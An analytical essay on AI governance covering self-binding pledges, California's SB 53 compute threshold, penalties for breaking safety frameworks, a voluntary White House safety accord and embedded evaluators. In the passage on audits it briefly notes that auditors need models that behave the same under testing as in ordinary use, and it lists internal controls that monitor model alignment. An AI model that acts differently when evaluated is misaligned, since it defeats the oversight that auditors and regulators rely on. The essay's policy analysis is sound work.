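Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, but he later became doubtful about applying it to politics. He suspected that people who write constitutions mostly bind others. He also pointed out that a society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, as the mast and crew did for Ulysses. He thought founders are often more excitable than the successors they are supposed to protect, because countries tend to write constitutions after wars and revolutions, when passions are high. A rule strict enough to prevent bad decisions can also prevent a good one in an emergency that its writers never imagined.

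The doubt about who is binding whom applies fairly directly to AI. When a leading company asks for a law that requires what it already does, the law mainly constrains its rivals. It may still be a good law, but the company isn't binding itself. The doubt about whether founders are calm also applies, in a different form. The people who wrote the first AI safety policies in 2023 weren't acting out of passion, but they knew very little about the systems they were writing for. Their successors know much more, though they are under more pressure.

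Adaptive regulation is a way for governments to act before they know enough. A government adopts a rule it expects to be partly wrong, collects evidence while the rule is in force, and revises it on a schedule. American air quality law works roughly like this. The Environmental Protection Agency has to review its main pollution limits every five years, although it has often finished late, sometimes only after a lawsuit.

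*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues think the law eases the dilemma by producing evidence, because companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. The state has bound itself to keep learning, but it can still choose almost any standard later.

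That preserves much of the option value of waiting, but only if somebody acts on the evidence. The officials and legislators who would revise the rule are open to the same lobbying that shaped it.

### Where the two cases part

People who argue for binding assume that the later decision-maker will be biased (a high *t* in the earlier test for a pledge), while people who argue for waiting assume that nobody can yet write down the right condition (a low *p*). Both assumptions can be true of the same decision.

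Suppose one in five new models is too dangerous to release. Releasing a dangerous model loses 100, and holding back a safe one loses 10. The error rates below are invented.

| Who or what decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impartial person, deciding later | 10% | 10% | 2.8 |
| A rule with a well-chosen condition | 20% | 30% | 6.4 |
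| A person under pressure, deciding later | 50% | 2% | 10.2 |
| A rule whose condition is out of date | 60% | 30% | 14.4 |

Even a clumsy rule does better than the person under pressure, who rarely holds back a safe model but releases half of the dangerous ones. If the rule's condition goes out of date, though, the person does better. Binding is worthwhile with a well-chosen condition if the person would otherwise release more than about 31 per cent of the dangerous models, but with an outdated condition only if they would release more than 71 per cent.

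Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about a pledge, because one distrusts executives and the other distrusts the people drafting the pledge. The table also suggests that finding someone more impartial to make the later decision may achieve more than improving the rule.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models". According to National Law Review, these are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

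A training-compute threshold relies on the forecast that the most capable models will be the ones that took the most computing power to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using compute on the grounds that developers were reaching higher capabilities through ever larger training runs. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The paper advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

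People who studied these thresholds worried mostly that too many models would cross them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The law firm Orrick, in its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), attributed the law's annual review of its definitions to the same worry.

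The line has so far failed in the opposite way. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

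A difference in counting doesn't explain this. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages. The law does not mention computing power used for failed experiments or for having one model write training data for another, so a developer could move work into those activities without getting closer to the law's computing threshold.

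This leaves a partial gap in coverage. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10²⁶. A company with one model above that threshold must still publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

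Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. If so, recommending that threshold is closer to self-binding than asking for a law that mainly constrains rivals.

A lower threshold will also go out of date. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower would cover models of that ability for only about two more years. Companies with plenty of chips and ordinary methods may also cross the threshold with unremarkable models.

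David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison by showing that some leading models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's worry about small firms is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's can exempt them from the heaviest duties.

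SB 53 is slow to update. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Only the legislature can make the changes, and a bill it passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

The legislature chose this arrangement over a faster one. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier draft let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but its sponsors removed that power to address opponents' concerns. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

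Governments have good reason to make companies disclose how they manage dangerous models, because companies under pressure will be tempted not to. But they have little reason to fix a compute threshold in statute, since the right number depends on how algorithms progress. A legislature could let an agency adjust the threshold within a stated range, or add a second trigger. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 ignores compute and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

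Giving an agency more freedom means trusting it more, and the agency would need information it can check. California's law tells the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. But AI companies generally keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic says outsiders had been overestimating its compute.

Other measures have their own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model more capable without moving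 closer to the limit. McCandlish wants regulators to look at abilities and at how much AI speeds up research. Those are more directly related to the danger, but Anthropic found it couldn't say whether its models had crossed lines of that kind.

The disclosure also affects proposals for a joint slowdown, some of which rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. As backslashN points out, if such models need less computing power than people assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train them. The commenter who guessed at Anthropic's larger models replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require, which could still be a lot.

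### Holding companies to what they publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

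These laws allow an outsider to enforce a company's promises, which Anthropic's pause pledge did not. But each company still chooses what to promise, so it can avoid a penalty either by keeping its promises or by making smaller ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

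Suppose a strict promise earns a company goodwill worth 3, and breaking it loses the company 5 without the law and 20 with it. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the promise, it is worth making either way, with an expected value of 2.5 without the law and 1 with it. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected value is 2 without the law and −1 with it, so with the law the company leaves the promise out. The public can rely more on the promises that remain, but it loses one that the company had an 80 per cent chance of keeping. With the law, a promise is worth making only if the chance of breaking it is below 15 per cent, which would exclude most promises about what a company will do several years from now.

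There is some evidence that companies separate what they can guarantee from what they hope to achieve. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This let the company keep publishing ambitious goals, but the law's penalty for breaking a framework applies most clearly to the compliance document.

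Fear of enforcement under SB 53 is unlikely to have started the revision, though it may have influenced the final wording of version 3.0. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, which also looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, months before the legislature passed the law.

An early dispute about OpenAI supports both views. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could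 also act autonomously over long periods.

Because of the law, critics could allege an offence rather than only complain that OpenAI had broken its word. OpenAI had to defend its reading of a particular sentence, but it also said it would clarify the sentence to match that reading. If disputes usually end that way, frameworks will become more precise and possibly less demanding.

The penalties alone are too small to bind a large company. If delaying a model by a week would lose a developer $50 million, breaking a promise to delay would still leave it $49 million better off after a certain fine of $1 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from publicity, investors or other lawsuits. A larger fine would deter more breaches, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to promise less.

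A required minimum would stop AI companies from promising almost nothing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced in November that the state was taking steps towards mandatory safety standards. The state can only require what it already knows how to specify, such as basic security or a duty to test, but companies could still promise more.

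Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can weaken a safeguard, release the model that the safeguard would have delayed, and explain the change afterwards. Requiring three months' notice before a weaker rule takes effect, while letting stricter rules apply at once, would make it harder to rewrite a framework for a model that is nearly ready. Kydland and Prescott recommended a delay for much the same reason. The notice period would occasionally prolong a bad rule, but only for three months.

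### Promising a procedure

A company can also promise to follow a procedure, such as an outside audit, without promising what it will do about the results. The most prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

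Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
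- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no deadline for any of this and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable.

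Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor to confirm that it followed its own checklist without asking whether the checklist was any good. The pact's lack of deadlines also makes a breach hard to identify, because a company with no outside auditor a year from now can say it is still looking for one.

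Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Trump said AI firms should police themselves. All three may be describing the same text, but only Amodei's description implies that more has to follow.

Procedural pledges seem to survive failed forecasts better. A promise to let outside auditors examine every major model can work even if all the forecasts behind Anthropic's pause pledge were wrong. If the danger turns out to come from hacking rather than biological weapons, the auditors can examine hacking. If capable models turn out to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the promise still applies, unless its author limited it to models above that threshold.

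But procedures depend on forecasts too. An annual audit may be frequent enough for a company that releases one major model a year, but useless if the company starts releasing one every two months. Auditors also need tests that work, enough expert staff, and models that behave the same way under testing as they do in ordinary use. A procedure can fail on any of these without anyone noticing, because the company can still produce the paperwork.

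Embedded evaluators are meant to deal with part of this. They are outsiders who work inside a company for long periods instead of visiting before a release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research AI itself performs. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants a law to require them across the industry.

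A company that gives outsiders access can still limit what they publish, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern in a race. The agreement entitled METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR about much of the rest.

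The more serious limit is that a procedure doesn't make anyone act on its findings. If the New York Times report about OpenAI is right, some people at the company foresaw problems and executives went ahead anyway. The accord's board committee comes closest to a remedy, but a board that also wants the model released may be satisfied with very little.

A stronger duty to respond to audits can prevent more problems than better audits would. Suppose that evaluators notice 80 per cent of serious problems and the company acts on half of what they report, which prevents 40 per cent. Perfect evaluators would raise that only to 50 per cent. If the company instead acted on 90 per cent of reports from the original evaluators, it would prevent 72 per cent.

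A company could accept such a duty without promising an open-ended pause. It could agree, for instance, that a serious warning from its evaluators automatically delays a release for 30 days, and that the board must publish its reasons if it then decides to go ahead. The evaluators would need the right to disclose that they had given the warning, or the company could deny that the 30 days had begun. If the warning proved to be a false alarm, the company would lose a month. The board could still release a dangerous model after the delay, but it would have to give its reasons publicly, and regulators and customers would have had some time to respond.
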